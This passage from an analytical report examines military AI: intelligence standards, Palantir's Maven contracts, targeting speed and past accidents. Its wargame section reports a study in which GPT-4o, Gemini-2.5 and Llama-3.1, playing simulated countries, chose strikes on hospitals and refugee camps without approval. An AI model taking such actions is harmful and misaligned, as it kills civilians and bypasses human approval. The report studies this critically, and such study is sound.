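### Which analytic standards can a model meet?

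American intelligence agencies already have rules against many of these faults. After the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes in a 2002 estimate, Congress passed a law in 2004 that led to Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015. It requires analysis to be objective, free of political influence, timely and based on all available sources, and to follow nine rules of "tradecraft", or professional method.

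Models can meet some of these requirements fairly easily. They work fast, and they can put the main message first, compare a new draft with the previous report and list any changed judgments. They can also suggest other explanations for the same events, as the directive requires of analysts. Within a minute, a model could make separate cases that the brigade at the border is exercising, preparing to attack or bluffing. But all three would rest on the same retrieved passages, so they may be less varied than they look.

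Language models can do only part of the work of sourcing. Analysts must identify their sources and describe their quality, including each source's access, motives and possible bias. A model can cite a passage and copy any source description that comes with it, but an analyst still has to read the passage to see whether it supports the claim, and the file may not record that an informant had a reason to lie. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions and judgments. McMahon argues that a tool would have to quote records exactly, avoid loaded descriptions unless asked for them, and explain the basis of any interpretation to do this. He thought in 2024 that AI tools might well be able to.

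Uncertainty is harder for a model to express correctly. The directive defines seven bands of probability, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. A model can use these terms, but its "likely" is informative only if the events it describes that way happen 55 to 80 per cent of the time. An agency could test this on past questions whose outcomes were not in the training data. Analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence, and a model's confidence should be low when it has been given only 20 of 200 reports. A model also cannot show that it has used all available sources when it has no way to identify what the search missed.

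People fall short of these standards too. A National Intelligence University research note found that analysts and agencies used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive did not define them. A model that always followed one definition would be more consistent, but it could make the same mistake every time.

A sourcing standard from December 2024 covers how analysts should cite AI-generated material, according to Federal News Network. Directive 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps staff responsible for analysis that uses AI. It also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Agencies can do this only if someone knows that AI was involved, and McMahon points out that an analyst may not know that software helped produce the findings they are working from.

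### Draft plans and *Red Lines and Grey Zones*

Armed forces also want models to propose courses of action. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft plans and orders and test courses of action in automated wargames. Normally a commander sets out the purpose and limits of an operation before staff develop options. If a model supplies ranked options before the commander has done this, those options can determine how the problem is defined.

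Suppose a militia is blocking a road that an aid convoy needs, and a language model produces a ranked list of three ways to clear it. The list frames the problem as the blocked road, but an officer who started from the aim of getting food to a town might think of another route, or of talking to the militia. The ranking also depends on how much weight the model gives to speed, risk and civilian harm, and a commander may never have discussed those weights.

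In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested which actions language models choose in a simulated air conflict, using a design adapted from earlier language-model wargames. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1. In each simulation, one model played six fictional countries for 14 turns, and each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes, split equally among military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Each model played the crisis ten times in each of three regions, for a total of 90 simulations.

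Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets as apparent breaches of distinction, the legal duty to attack only military objectives. Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, but they require careful judgment about civilian harm.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
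| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Llama-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only two models with a statistically significant difference in civilian strikes per simulation. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that looks restrained in a short test may be less restrained in a long one.

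Drinkall tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, but Gemini-2.5 chose dual-use strikes 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. Few other regional differences were significant, though ten runs per region are too few to rule out smaller effects.

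The six countries could make up to 252 choices in a simulation, so even Llama-3.1's civilian strikes made up little more than 1 per cent of the possible total. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and acknowledges that the list of actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression. The models also acted without approval, whereas an officer could reject a proposal to bomb a hospital. All three models are now old, and their rates should not be applied to the models of 2026. The finding most likely to last is that the models chose differently when given an identical crisis, which means that an armed force choosing a supplier is also choosing a pattern of recommendations.

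### The case for use

The software should be compared with what people would do without it. An analyst with 200 reports and one afternoon may open only 20, and not necessarily the best 20. A model can go through all 200 one by one and note whether each supports or contradicts the idea of an exercise. This takes more computing than a quick search but greatly reduces the risk of missing the 10 warnings.

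Models are also well suited to red-teaming, which means attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. An officer can ask for ten ways a plan might fail and judge each one. If eight are silly, reading them takes a few minutes, and one good objection could save the operation. But it would be a mistake to treat a model's failure to find a weakness as evidence that the plan has none. A second model may help, and the CIA is looking to use several suppliers, partly so that no single company's usage limits can constrain it. However, models trained on much the same text will still miss some of the same weaknesses.

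Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that decision-support software could do much more outside targeting. They cite the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where 20 people using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. They see room for similar gains in resupplying artillery with ammunition and in planning daily air missions, which now takes 72 hours. Both tasks require staff to combine a lot of scattered information. They think the main obstacle is access to data, not the software. Once units share their slides and spreadsheets, language models could help extract figures from them.

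Ammunition supply is a promising use because staff can quickly see whether the shells arrived and correct the system if they didn't. But neither proposal is entirely separate from targeting. Air planning includes nominating targets and choosing weapons for them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want faster resupply partly because artillery that finds and engages targets faster runs out of ammunition sooner. Resupply software can therefore increase the number of strikes even if it never suggests a target.

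## How contracts and company interests shape what the system shows

In September 2026 the US Army awarded Palantir $48.1 million for software to modernise its ammunition management, according to Terrill's *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026). Contracts like this affect commanders, few of whom will read them, because they influence which data an armed force pays to connect, which features a company has to build and which results it has to report.

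### How the Pentagon bought Maven

In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year, fixed-price contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. The Defense Department's award notice lists one bid solicited and one received. According to Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024), the contract expanded access from a limited number of operators trying out a prototype to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport.

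A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling, the most that officials may order under it, by $795 million to nearly $1.3 billion. An Army official quoted in DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) said the increase was meant to cover expected demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made". HigherGov, a database of government purchasing, lists about $329 million committed under the contract, roughly a quarter of the ceiling.

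In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record, with formal approval and its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. Feinberg wrote that this would provide "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Stable funding helps commanders who depend on the software, but it also gives officials fewer occasions to ask whether they should buy something else.

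In August, the Pentagon directed up to $243.9 million more to Palantir without competition, according to a leaked memo described in Stanciuc's *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* (2026). The memo, with the subject line "Funding Palantir", cited none of the legal grounds for skipping a competition. It also ordered agencies to find uses for Palantir's software, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). Officials normally identify a need before looking for a product. An agency that starts with the product may move its data onto the platform whether or not the platform suits the data.

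Competition for this work was clearly weak, so the Pentagon had less to compare Palantir's product with, though the product was not necessarily worse than the alternatives. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, add that the Pentagon bought Maven licences as "commercial items". Sellers of such items do not have to certify their costs, on the theory that other customers keep the price down. But few other customers need software that handles classified targeting data. An official who wants a new warning on the display may have no good way to judge whether the company's price for it is fair.

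### Which data reach the map, and in what form

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since grown significantly. Many sensors use their own data formats, so engineers have to write software to translate each one and update it when the format changes. Shannon Clark of Palantir told reporters in 2024 that the company would integrate any sensor or AI tool the government bought and wanted in Maven, according to Albon. She would not say which military systems were already connected. *Palantir Wins $480 Million Army Contract For Maven AI Technology* (Chowdhry, 2024) reports that the Pentagon separately paid Palantir to bring other suppliers' tools into a data environment that the government owns and Palantir operates.

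By this account, the government chooses the sources, and a source without a budget is left out. Suppose a command can afford one more connection this year, either to a new radar or to an aid agency's list of clinics. The radar has a programme office with money and a manufacturer that wants the connection. The aid agency has neither, so the command will probably choose the radar even if the list would prevent more mistakes. This is an inference about incentives, and no public record shows officials making such a choice. CSIS says that Maven does show information on civilian populations on the same display as the targets, but doesn't say how current or complete that information is.

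Once a source is connected, its contents have to fit the platform's data model, which defines the types of object the software recognises, the properties each type can have and the links between them. A simple model might contain buildings, vehicles, units and strikes, and give each building a location, a use and a target status. If it has no property for the date somebody last checked a building's use, an analyst can still type the date in a note, but the map cannot show old records in a different colour and nobody can search for all the buildings that need another check. Similarly, if the model allows each building only one use, with no dates, the map may still show a barracks after a clinic has moved into the empty building.

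These gaps are usually fixable. Palantir keeps the rights to its core platform, but the government owns the Maven-specific logic configured on top. A property is therefore more likely to be missing because nobody asked or paid for it than because the software could not hold it. However, the Defense Innovation Board (2018), which advises the Pentagon, recommended in a draft that the department buy existing software for common functions and change its own processes to fit. This is good advice for payroll, but in targeting, some of the steps that look inefficient are legal checks, and an armed force that changes its procedure to fit a product could lose one of them.

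### What counts as success

Officials and Palantir mostly describe Maven's success in terms of speed and scale. The software helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, and CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before. On an earnings call, Palantir promoted a comparison between 20 staff using AI and the 2,000 used in the 2003 Iraq war, according to The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000*. CSIS traces that comparison to an assessment of the Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. An exercise can measure how fast a small team processes targets, but it is much less suited to finding out who was in a building.

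None of these figures would look worse if more of the targets were wrong. The Iran campaign's total would be 13,000 targets whether 130 of them (1 per cent) or 1,300 (10 per cent) were mistakes.

It is not known whether Maven's contracts reward Palantir for the number of targets processed. The public notices give prices and completion dates but no performance measures. They show that the Pentagon buys software licences, so Palantir has an interest in more people using Maven. This gives the company a reason to make the software quick and pleasant to use, which commanders generally want too. But a prompt that makes an officer find a second source before continuing would make the software look slow in a demonstration. At a fixed price, any work the contract does not require, such as tracing wrong targets months later, also reduces the company's profit. A report from the National Academies, which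 advise the US government on science, says more generally that the market is unlikely to "deliver what it is not incentivized to deliver".

The Army's augmented-reality headset shows what can happen when a buyer leaves out a basic measure. Toh and Ayoub recount that the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion in 2021. The next year, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using the headset in battle. By 2023 the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and most soldiers who tried the headset reported at least one physical impairment. Soldiers can complain to their officers about such problems, but the family of someone killed in a mistaken strike has no contact with the office that manages the software.

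Officials could write other measures into a contract, such as the share of proposed targets that later proved wrong or the age of the data behind each target. But a company paid for a low error rate has little reason to look hard for errors, so someone else would have to count them. The Pentagon has not been strong on measurement either. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the department had not yet set concrete goals or tracked progress for the wider effort to connect sensors and commanders that Maven serves.

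### Secrecy over error rates

Few accuracy figures for American systems are public. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent in snow. Soldiers identified it correctly 84 per cent of the time. In 2021 an Air Force system detected missile threats correctly only 25 per cent of the time when the footage came from a different angle than its training data. These results are old, and the software has very probably improved. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically, but it gives no newer error rates.

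There are good military reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew that snow halved a detector's accuracy would move tanks when it snowed. Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors, and American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

The more serious problem is that the Pentagon itself may not have the figures. Its Defense Innovation Unit, which links it to technology companies, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets on how they tested their AI and prevented manipulation. Toh and Ayoub report that a 2022 review found suppliers tended to omit even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The review described the department as "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". Scale AI, which sells the Pentagon language-model tools, has also developed a framework for testing such models. That is a conflict of interest, though there is no report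 that the company made a test easier. The Pentagon also has too few testers of its own.

Missing measurements and contract terms limit what the display can show. Designers could label each yellow box on a winter map with the detector's error rate in snow, but only if someone has measured that rate and the contract lets the government have the result.

### The cost of changing supplier

Maven's language model turned out to be replaceable. In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI after a dispute over Anthropic's terms of use, and that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Earlier in the year, however, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said that he could not simply "turn on a few other models", because connecting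 a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

Sankar's company benefits if customers see models as interchangeable parts of a platform they keep. "No operational impact" may mean only that the service kept running. In Drinkall's simulations, different models chose different actions in the same crisis, so a new model may well have changed the summaries and suggestions that officers receive.

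Replacing the platform would be a much larger job. The Pentagon would have to rebuild the data connections, recreate the object types and the links between them, set up permissions again and retrain more than 100,000 users. It would probably have to run both systems side by side for a while, including during any war under way at the time. There is no public estimate of the cost. The Army has merged all 75 of its Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Toh and Ayoub note that some newer defence companies, such as Shield AI, rely on Palantir for key components.

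A customer that can't easily leave has less power to insist on a feature the supplier doesn't want to build. But the supplier also depends on the customer. Palantir received nearly $2 billion from the US government in 2025, according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026), so the company would be unwise to refuse a determined request from the Pentagon.

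### Ding's study of military accidents

The best evidence that buying practices affect what operators see comes from older systems. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that many military accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors agree on a design. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will use it try it near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Confusing displays and known faults therefore remain when the software enters service.

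On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had supplied correct data showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display had no indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different moments in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. He said that he sent the Navy the software requirements and got only one meeting of a few hours in response. The official investigation report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

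Ding finds a similar history behind the Patriot air-defence system. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen, and locked on to a third, whose pilot responded by destroying the battery. These were three of the system's 12 engagements in the war. The system had already had trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones in training, but the Army and the contractor, Raytheon, had left user evaluation until development was almost complete.

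In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Investigators criticised the destroyer's touch-screen steering, which the Navy had bought without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. Crews had been switching off the touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident.

Ding contrasts this with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development team, which worked in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours.

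Three accidents and one success are too few to show how often late user input causes harm. Each accident also had other causes, including tired or poorly trained crews and very little time to decide, and Ding acknowledges that Kessel Run proved itself in only one operation, where a mistake would have done less harm. But not all of the criticism comes from hindsight. Three weeks after the Vincennes disaster, government auditors published a report, based on interviews conducted before it, that listed many weaknesses in the testing of Aegis. Crews in those tests could often guess when and from which direction a threat would appear.

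The missing altitude indicator also links procurement to what a screen shows about as directly as any example could. Jaffe's account does not say that RCA rejected the indicator to save money, so the example does not establish a profit motive.

### The companies' case

Palantir and its supporters can cite much of this history in their defence. The Vincennes and Patriot disasters involved systems that established contractors had built to government requirements, long before the Pentagon bought Maven. The Defense Innovation Board (2019) called the Pentagon's approach to software "broken" and a leading source of risk, because it took too long and kept useful tools from troops. Ellen Lord and Dan Patt, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think-tank, point to the F-35 fighter, for which a new block of software can take years to plan, test and deliver. *Statement by Shyam Sankar* (2024),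 from Palantir's technology chief, urges Congress to help the Pentagon field new technology "at speed, at scale".

The argument about updates is strong. If a detector fails in snow, a supplier that releases software every few weeks can correct it before the next winter. Ding also thinks that commercial companies used to working this way could reduce the risk of accidents, though he warns that adapting their products to military users' comments may cost too much. But frequent updates improve accuracy only if users report mistakes and somebody tests each new version, and a bad update would reach all of Maven's users quickly. Fast updates also do not require a commercial supplier, since Kessel Run was a government team. Users' ability to get a fault fixed seems to matter more than who owns the code.

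Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to a March 2026 news report republished by LexisNexis. In November 2026 it began to emphasise civilian protection. *Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) links this change to the company's political challenge in Washington. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing to investigate its government contracts, and the company has hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, as an adviser. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the Minab school strike.

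The timing suggests a commercial motive, but a map that clearly marks an occupied school protects the children in it whatever the company's reasons for drawing it. If buyers start to ask for such features, companies that now have an incentive to favour speed could have one to favour caution as well. A contract that paid for these features, and for checks on whether they worked, would be better evidence of that change than a sales pitch.

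### What would prove that an incentive changed an output

No public account of Maven documents Palantir changing what the software shows in order to earn more. Outsiders would struggle to detect it if it happened, because the evidence would be in Palantir's and the Pentagon's records.

Version histories would be a good place to start looking for commercial influence. They might show that the minimum score for drawing a yellow box fell shortly before a contract renewal, so that more targets appeared, and that no new accuracy test justified the change. The timing would be suspicious but could be a coincidence. Messages showing that a manager rejected an engineer's proposed warning because it would hurt sales would be much stronger evidence.

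If one command's contract rewarded volume and another's rewarded verified accuracy, testers could also run the same archived footage through both versions of the software. A longer and less accurate target list from the first would be consistent with the incentives, but investigators would still have to find out who asked for the difference. Military officers, not a supplier, reportedly set Lavender's threshold in Gaza, and an American commander who wants more targets could ask for a lower threshold without any encouragement from Palantir.

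## How the chain is shortened and where the time pressure lands

Officials and Palantir advertise speed more than any other benefit, but software shortens some parts of the decision chain more than others. American planners normally need 72 hours to prepare a day of air strikes. They produce an air tasking order, which gives each aircraft its target, route, timing and refuelling. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think it has survived because the planning is complex and the tools are limited. They list how many hours each stage takes and which parts software could take over.

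| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What software could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | 72 to 60 | Not assessed |
| Developing and ranking targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list in place of many spreadsheets and slides |
| Choosing weapons and assigning aircraft | 48 to 18 | Draft the schedule; gather data for the choice of weapon, which people still make |
| Writing and sending the orders | 18 to 12 | Draft nearly everything for people to review |

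Assigning aircraft is the most promising step because it resembles the scheduling that parcel companies already automate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to take a few hours, mostly for review, instead of 12 to 18. If assigning aircraft took 3 hours instead of 15, and writing the orders took 1 hour instead of 6, the cycle would take 55 hours instead of 72. That would make it only 1.3 times as fast, before any gain in developing targets.

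The savings are larger where staff spend most of their time moving information around. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that his staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS. They copied detections by hand from one system to another. Automating this can also prevent mistakes, such as a planner with yesterday's spreadsheet sending an aircraft to bomb a building that a colleague has since moved to the no-strike list.

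### Boyd's loop and the military case for speed

Much military thinking about speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. A fighter pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out. That changes the situation, so both pilots have to start again. The pilot who completes the loop faster can act before the other has understood the last move, so the slower pilot keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

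Armed forces apply the same idea to whole campaigns. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants legal limits on autonomous weapons, accepts that the faster side has a structural advantage and says AI helps mainly with observing and orienting. But orienting means interpreting what one sees, and speed does not help a commander who mistakes a school for a barracks.

The case for speed is clearest when targets move. In the Second World War, turning photographs into a finished set of targets could take weeks or months (Jones and Kinsella, 2026, *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*). In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off, and could be miles away by the time American radar located the launch site. Armed drones later shortened the chain without AI, because the aircraft that found a target could also fire at it.

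Incoming fire is another good reason to hurry, because soldiers under shelling need to find the enemy's guns before those guns fire again or move. A long review can lead to deaths on the soldiers' own side. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson recounts that in 2022 an American cell in Europe passed locations to Ukraine, whose forces sometimes acted on them within seconds.

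Pentagon planners also want a faster pace throughout a war. From 2014, Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, promoted a strategy of making decisions faster than China and Russia could. But if both sides speed up, they may leave each other less time to think.

Speed can also protect civilians. A shorter gap between the check and the strike might have saved the two women who died in the Israeli attack on the money changer.

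Most of these arguments support a short delay between seeing a particular target and striking it. They have much less bearing on how many targets a force should strike in a day. A missile launcher may leave in minutes, but a headquarters will usually be in the same place tomorrow, so another day of checking does little harm unless the people or equipment inside are about to move. Jones and Kinsella quote the Pentagon's AI strategy, which says that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". That passage seems to be about how fast to adopt AI, but an organisation that takes this view of adopting software may well apply it to using the software.

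### What happens when only part of the chain gets faster

A simple formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, gives the effect of accelerating part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the accelerated steps, and *s* is how many times faster those steps become. The other steps, which make up the remaining 1 − *p*, take as long as before.

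The Artificial Bureaucracy essay *Kill Chain* reports that Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw Project Maven, said analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on mundane tasks. Suppose a chain takes ten hours, with eight spent on such tasks and two on human review. If software does the tasks 100 times faster, they take about five minutes. The whole chain then takes about two hours and five minutes, which is 4.8 times as fast, and review makes up 96 per cent of that time. Even if the tasks took no time at all, the chain would be only five times as fast, because review would still take two hours.

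A commander who wants to go faster than that has to shorten the review. Before the software was introduced, halving the review would have saved one hour in ten. Now it cuts the chain from about 125 minutes to 65, nearly doubling its speed, because the review takes as long as before but makes up almost all of the remaining time.

With Cukor's figures, the chain becomes about 25 times as fast, and analysis grows from 3 per cent of the total time to about 76 per cent. This could benefit analysis, but analysts get no more minutes for each target unless somebody decides to give them more.

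The formula describes the delay for one target, but the number of targets a staff can handle in a day also depends on how many people review them. A staff of 100 might have 80 people moving data and 20 reviewing targets. Once software does nearly all the work of the 80, an army could train most of them as reviewers. The staff could then review nearly five times as many targets without spending less time on each, or spend nearly five times as long on each of the same number. If the army instead sends the 80 elsewhere and still asks for five times as many targets, each target gets a fifth of the review time it had before.

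Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders who see software move information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgments need.

### Twenty people and 2,000

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the source of the comparison between 20 people and 2,000, which Palantir has used to promote its software. The XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practised finding, identifying and ranking targets, assigning each target to a unit, and firing. The exercises progressed from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets.

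Probasco reports that the Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in American history. Field Artillery's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports the Corps's own claim that the time from identifying a target to striking it fell from days to minutes.

Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. They studied how the Army built the system and deliberately left out operational details, so they do not define "performance" or give error rates for either cell. A practice range also has no enemy trying to deceive the sensors, and wrong decisions there do not kill anyone.

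It is also unclear whether the two groups did the same work. According to Heinloo's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, about 672 people staffed the whole air operations centre on the first night of the 2003 war, so the figure of 2,000 must include people elsewhere or at other times. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* reports that the 2003 cell could decide on a strike in minutes but had to consult other planners in the centre before any attack. The cell also estimated the danger to civilians before each strike and looked for ways to reduce it, according to Stutz's *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (2003). If the 2,000 include the people who did these checks and the 20 do not, some of the reduction in staff only reflects a difference in who was counted.

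Not all of the gain is due to AI. Maven gave artillery staff direct access to satellite images they had struggled to get, and it replaced a manual approval process with a digital one. An ordinary shared database might have achieved part of this. The comparison is still good evidence that a small staff with modern software can process a great many targets, but it doesn't show that they judge those targets as well as a larger staff would.

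Army leaders want to go further, to 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Artificial Bureaucracy calculates that this is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds of one person's time per decision if 20 people share the work. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all look at every target, each gets 24 seconds. No public source shows that a unit has reached this goal in combat.

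### The tempo of the Iran campaign

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to military fact sheets cited in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). Official counts rose to more than 1,250 after 48 hours (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*), about 6,000 by day 13 (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026) and more than 11,000 by day 29 (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026). Cameron Stanley's figure for 38 days was 13,000. The differences between these counts give a rough daily rate.

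| Period | Additional targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 250 | 250 |
| Days 3–13 | 4,750 | 430 |
| Days 14–29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

Most of the counts are rounded minimums, so the second day's figure in particular could be very inaccurate. But the first day was clearly exceptional.

Twenty people on duty throughout that day would have had 28,800 minutes of working time between them, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. This figure is only illustrative, because the number of people who worked on the strikes is not public and some of the work was done beforehand. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*.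 If planners had already prepared 900 of the targets, the same 20 people would have had nearly five hours of working time for each of the other 100.

Preparation moves the work earlier, and a file can go out of date before it is used. For the Minab school, which American forces struck on the first day, any pressure on analysts in the months before the war may have mattered more than the minutes available that morning. Moving and newly found targets probably made up a larger share later in the campaign, and for those the time available on the day matters much more.

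It is hard to tell how much of the tempo came from AI. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools could do in seconds what used to take hours or even days, but he did not name the systems. Manson has reported that Maven was among them, but she points out in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the first-day total was not necessarily due to AI.

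CSIS calls that total ten times what was possible before Maven. But The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* puts it at nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq, which U.S. forces carried out without Maven. The tenfold figure makes more sense as a measure of how many targets a staff can process than of how many a force can strike. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and crews, which faster software does not increase.

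### Does the saved time go to thought or to more targets?

Project Maven's original promise was that software would review the video so that analysts had time to think. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour or judgment, but it cites no measurement of either. In their study of ammunition supply, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco are more cautious, saying that staff could use the time saved to react faster or to spend longer examining plans and alternatives, depending on the circumstances.

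Critics expect the time saved to be used on more targets. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan argues that the room for deliberation shrinks when commanders associate success with speed and scale. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson describes an American artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He could see little of why the software had flagged them. His account is worrying, but it comes from one soldier and does not show how long his colleagues spent on each target or how many they rejected.

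Where the saved time goes probably depends on what is in short supply. In Gaza, vetted targets had run short and leaders were asking for more, so time saved on one target went to the next.

In Iran, target processing may not have limited the number of American strikes. GZERO Media reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. American forces struck about 340 a day on average. If the 5,000 figure is right, their staff could in principle have spent almost 15 times as long on each target without reducing the number of strikes. Nobody outside the military knows whether they did. The Pentagon could help answer this by publishing the average review time per target and the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected.

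There is some evidence that a slower pace helps. Artificial Bureaucracy describes a study by John Fyfe, an American lieutenant colonel, of the air operations centre in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers, who led some of the shifts, weighed risks and benefits more methodically before approving strikes. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. They also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so these results cannot be attributed to the slower pace alone.

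Extra time helps little if reviewers spend it rereading the same file. In 1999 American planners meant to hit a Yugoslav government supply office but bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The military's database did not show that the embassy had moved, and several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before. A phone call to someone who knew the city might have helped more than another week of the same reviews.

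### Numerical cut-offs for civilian deaths

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. This rule, called proportionality, requires a commander to weigh two very different things in each case, which software cannot easily speed up. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) examines the use of a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which fits a fast process much better.

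Headquarters sets a cut-off for civilian deaths in advance, based on the military advantage it expects. For each proposed strike, staff or software estimate how many civilians will die. If the estimate is below the cut-off, an officer may be able to authorise the strike without higher approval or further legal steps. If it is above, the case goes to someone more senior. The United States has used such cut-offs, as have some of its allies in joint operations.

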